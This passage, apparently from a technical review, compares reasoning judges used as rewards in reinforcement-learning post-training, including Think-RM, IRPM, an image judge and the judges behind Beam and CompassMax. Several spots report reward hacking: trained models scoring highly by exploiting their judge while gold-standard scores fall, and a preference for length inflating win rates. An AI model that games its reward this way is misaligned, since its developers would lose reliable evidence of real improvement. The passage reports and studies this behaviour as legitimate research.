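One version of Think-RM rates how strongly it prefers the winner, from 1 to 3, and this rating becomes the size of $d_{ij}$. The other version only names a winner, and the size is 1 divided by the number of reasoning tokens. This treats long reasoning as a sign of a close comparison, so a verdict after 500 tokens gets four times the weight of one after 2,000. But reasoning length is an imperfect measure of closeness, because a judge may also reason at length when the responses are long or technical.

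When all verdicts have equal weight, the numerator is wins minus losses, so the method is close to counting wins, but it handles contradictory verdicts differently. If four responses A, B, C and D rank in a clear order, they get +1.06, +0.35, −0.35 and −1.06. If A, B and C instead beat each other in a cycle and all beat D, they each get +0.35 and D still gets −1.06. Under GRPO's usual formula with win rates, the cycle would increase D's penalty from −1.34 to −1.73, because the standard deviation shrinks when the other three are tied.

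Hong and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts, with four responses and therefore six comparisons per prompt. As a baseline, they trained the same model with a scalar Bradley-Terry reward model. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge. The adjusted rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Adjusted win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average response length |
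|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.5 | 31.1 | 2,296 |
| Scalar model | 27.5 | 33.1 | 2,300 |
| Pairwise judge, short human-style explanations, four votes | 31.9 | 40.3 | 2,430 |
| Think-RM, winner only | 31.6 | 47.2 | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, with strength of preference | 31.9 | 42.7 | 2,574 |

All the pairwise judges produced better models than the scalar reward model did. But the scalar reward model was trained on only a few thousand examples, and scalar models do poorly with so little data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairwise format.

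Long reasoning did not help after adjusting for GPT-4's preference for longer responses. The model trained with the winner-only Think-RM had the highest raw win rate, but its responses were 24% longer than before, and its adjusted win rate was no better than that of the model trained with the short-explanation judge. Hong and colleagues note that the two judges were almost equally accurate on this kind of prompt (65.0% and 64.4%), probably because the prompts were fairly easy. A developer would have little reason to use long reasoning on such data.

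### Reasoning judges in longer training runs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges on open-ended requests at a larger scale. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold standard" and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its judgments. They then used the small judges as rewards in GRPO and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting models on 1,000 new requests. This let them compare the small judges' rewards with the gold standard's scores.

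Most of the judges read one response at a time because the researchers thought comparing pairs would take too much compute for the main experiments. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, having been trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Models trained with the immediate-scoring judges kept getting higher scores from those judges, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Both scores rose for models trained with the reasoning judges. However, models trained with either kind of judge scored highly partly by exploiting the judge, so high scores here are weak evidence of better responses.

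Judges that reasoned longer also worked better. Three versions of the eight-billion-parameter judge learned from gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment, and their agreement with the gold standard was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively, where 100 is perfect. Models trained with the longest-reasoning judge also got the highest gold-standard scores. Even that judge usually stayed far below the limit of 4,096 tokens that Liu and colleagues allowed.

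They also found that imitating the gold standard's reasoning was essential. Judges trained only through reinforcement learning agreed with the gold standard somewhat less often and led to falling gold-standard scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of creative writing, reports a different pattern for a four-billion-parameter judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.7% when it imitated reasoning by Qwen3-32B, and to 83.2% with GRPO. Imitation may have helped less there because the reasoning came from a different model than the one that set the standard. Those percentages also measure accuracy on fixed examples, which Liu and colleagues found poorly predicts a judge's effect in training.

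For their pairwise experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two responses. The table shows how often it agreed with the gold standard, in percent.

| Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| After training | 90.0 | 94.8 |

After training, the judge's disagreement rate was 5.2% with reasoning and 10.0% without it. The researchers then used each trained judge to train Llama-3.1-8B. The reward for each response was its win rate against the others in its group. As with the single-response judges, gold-standard scores stayed high only when the judge reasoned.

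The average win rate in a group is always one half, no matter how good the responses are, so a developer can't tell from the average reward whether the model is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing their model's responses with GPT-4o's, and a developer who uses Elo ratings would need a similar outside reference.

Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a single-response judge on the same hardware. The gap widens as groups grow, because going from 8 responses to 16 doubles the number of single-response calls but raises the number of pairwise calls from 28 to 120. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours with a single-response judge, so at the same ratio it would take about 30 days with the pairwise judge. The researchers ran no larger pairwise experiments because of the time required.

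### Learning from pairs, scoring one response at a time

In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid the extra computation of pairwise comparison during training. Their judge learns from pairs but reads one response at a time, like J1's single-response judge and CE-RM. For each response, the judge writes a critique and then gives a score from 0 to 10.

For each training pair, the judge evaluates the better response four times and the worse one four times, all in separate calls. The training program compares each score with the other response's average. Suppose the better response gets 8, 7, 7 and 5, with an average of 6.75, and the worse one gets 7, 6, 6 and 5, with an average of 6. The evaluations that gave the better response 8, 7 and 7 each earn +1 because those scores are above 6, and the one that gave it 5 earns −1. The evaluations that gave the worse response 6, 6 and 5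 each earn +1 because those scores are below 6.75, and the one that gave it 7 earns −1. If the human annotators called the better response "much better", a score must beat the other response's average by more than one point to earn +1.

Song and colleagues also tried a reward based directly on the Bradley-Terry probability, which keeps increasing as the two scores move apart. Training collapsed because the judge kept widening the gap even after it had the order right. Comparing scores with an average avoids this problem, because moving a score further past the threshold doesn't increase the reward.

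The pairwise format still produced a slightly more accurate judge for the same training compute. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in both formats and averaged its accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Judgments sampled per training pair | Pairwise judge | IRPM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 74.0 |
| 16 | 75.1 | 73.7 |

The result was different when the judges' scores were used to train another model. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct and changed only the reward model. With one score per response from the 32-billion-parameter IRPM, accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with RRM-32B. IRPM needed 8 calls per query, while RRM needed 32 under the sampling scheme of Guo and colleagues. When Song and colleagues averaged four IRPM scores per response, which also takes 32 calls, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1,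 another pairwise reasoning judge.

The comparison with RRM shows that a developer can get good results without pairwise comparison during training. It doesn't show that single scores are better rewards than pairwise verdicts, because IRPM started from the newer Qwen3-32B and the two models were trained on different data. IRPM used about 21,000 human preferences, while RRM used a much larger collection.

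In a larger test, training with IRPM's rewards raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA. Training with reference answers had reached 66.6% and 43.4% with four times as much data.

Song and colleagues also measured the time each approach took, using the same base model, data and hardware for the two judges.

| Stage | RM-R1 (pairwise) | IRPM |
|---|---|---|
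| Training the judge | 60 hours | 82 hours |
| Training the other model with it | 108 hours | 47 hours |
| Total | 168 hours | 129 hours |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train, but its first use saves at least that much time. A developer who used the same judge for several training runs would save another 61 hours on each additional run.

### A similar judge for images

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for image generation. Its nine-billion-parameter judge scores generated and edited images one at a time. For each image, the judge writes a list of things to check in that image, answers yes or no to each, summarizes the results and gives a score.

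Bai and colleagues first trained the judge on about 48,000 annotated examples with scores, then on about 4,000 preference pairs. They added the pairs because the judge learns little about small differences from scores alone. For example, two edited images that both follow the instruction may get similar high scores even though one looks much more realistic. The judge still sees one image at a time, and the training program compares the two images in a pair only when it calculates the reward.

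Bai and colleagues ran into the same problem with Bradley-Terry rewards as Song and colleagues. The judge could always get more reward by widening the gap between the two images' scores, and its scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. Bai and colleagues also solved this by comparing each score with the average for the other image and giving no extra reward once the difference passed a set margin.

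The pairs improved the judge, but less than the annotated scores did. On GenAI-T2I, a test of generated images, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 70.1% with the annotated scores and then to 71.2% with the pairs. On the editing part of MMRB2, another benchmark, it rose from 30.9% to 53.0% and then to 58.2%.

The judge also worked as a reward. It raised the image editor SenseNova-U1.5 from 4.30 to 4.52 on the ImgEdit benchmark, while EditScore, which is eight times the new judge's size, raised it to 4.51. After 300 training steps, the spread of rewards within a group had shrunk by 14.9% with the new judge and by 50.5% with EditScore. GRPO needs some spread to learn, so the new judge might remain useful for longer. Bai and colleagues didn't test a pairwise judge as the reward, so we can't compare the two formats for images.

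### What developers use in production

Two model reports describe using a pairwise judge as a reward to train a finished model. Both compare each new response with a fixed reference response instead of comparing the new responses with each other, so eight new responses need eight calls.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes using this method to train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a large reasoning model. When a reference answer is available, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning judge compares the model's response with it. The response earns 1 if it is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. Unlike RRM, this judge can declare a tie, and its developers added 6,000 tied examples to its training data. Ties matter because a response as good as the reference should earn the reward every time.

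The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a pairwise judge as the main reward in GRPO. The judge compares each response with an "anchor" response to the same prompt, and the anchor's position, first or second, is the same for every response in the prompt's group. If the judge favours the first position, this bias helps or hurts every response in the group equally, and GRPO removes most of it by subtracting the group's average reward. Fixing the order requires no additional judge calls, unlike running every comparison in both orders.

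Beam's developers found that the judge's verdicts worked better as rewards than two alternatives. The first was to score each response separately, but the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO can stretch such scores by dividing by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies any noise in them. The second was to use the judge's internal preference values, but these gave almost the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent differences.

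This result conflicts with the success of IRPM, but a pointwise judge trained to separate close responses might have used more of the score range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes comparing responses with an anchor, which avoids the extra computation that led Song and colleagues to stop using pairs.

An anchor has to be about as good as the responses it is compared with. If verdicts are independent and can only be a win or a loss, a group of eight responses that each have a 50% chance of beating the anchor will all get the same result less than 1% of the time. If the model improves until it wins 90% of comparisons, all eight win 43% of the time, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. A developer can replace the anchor with a stronger response as training progresses. A round robin doesn't have this problem, because the responses improve together.

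Beam's judge also preferred longer responses, so the developers subtracted a penalty that grew with the length of the final answer. Beam's rating in the developers' own tests peaked early and then collapsed with the first version of the training procedure, but rose throughout training with the final version.
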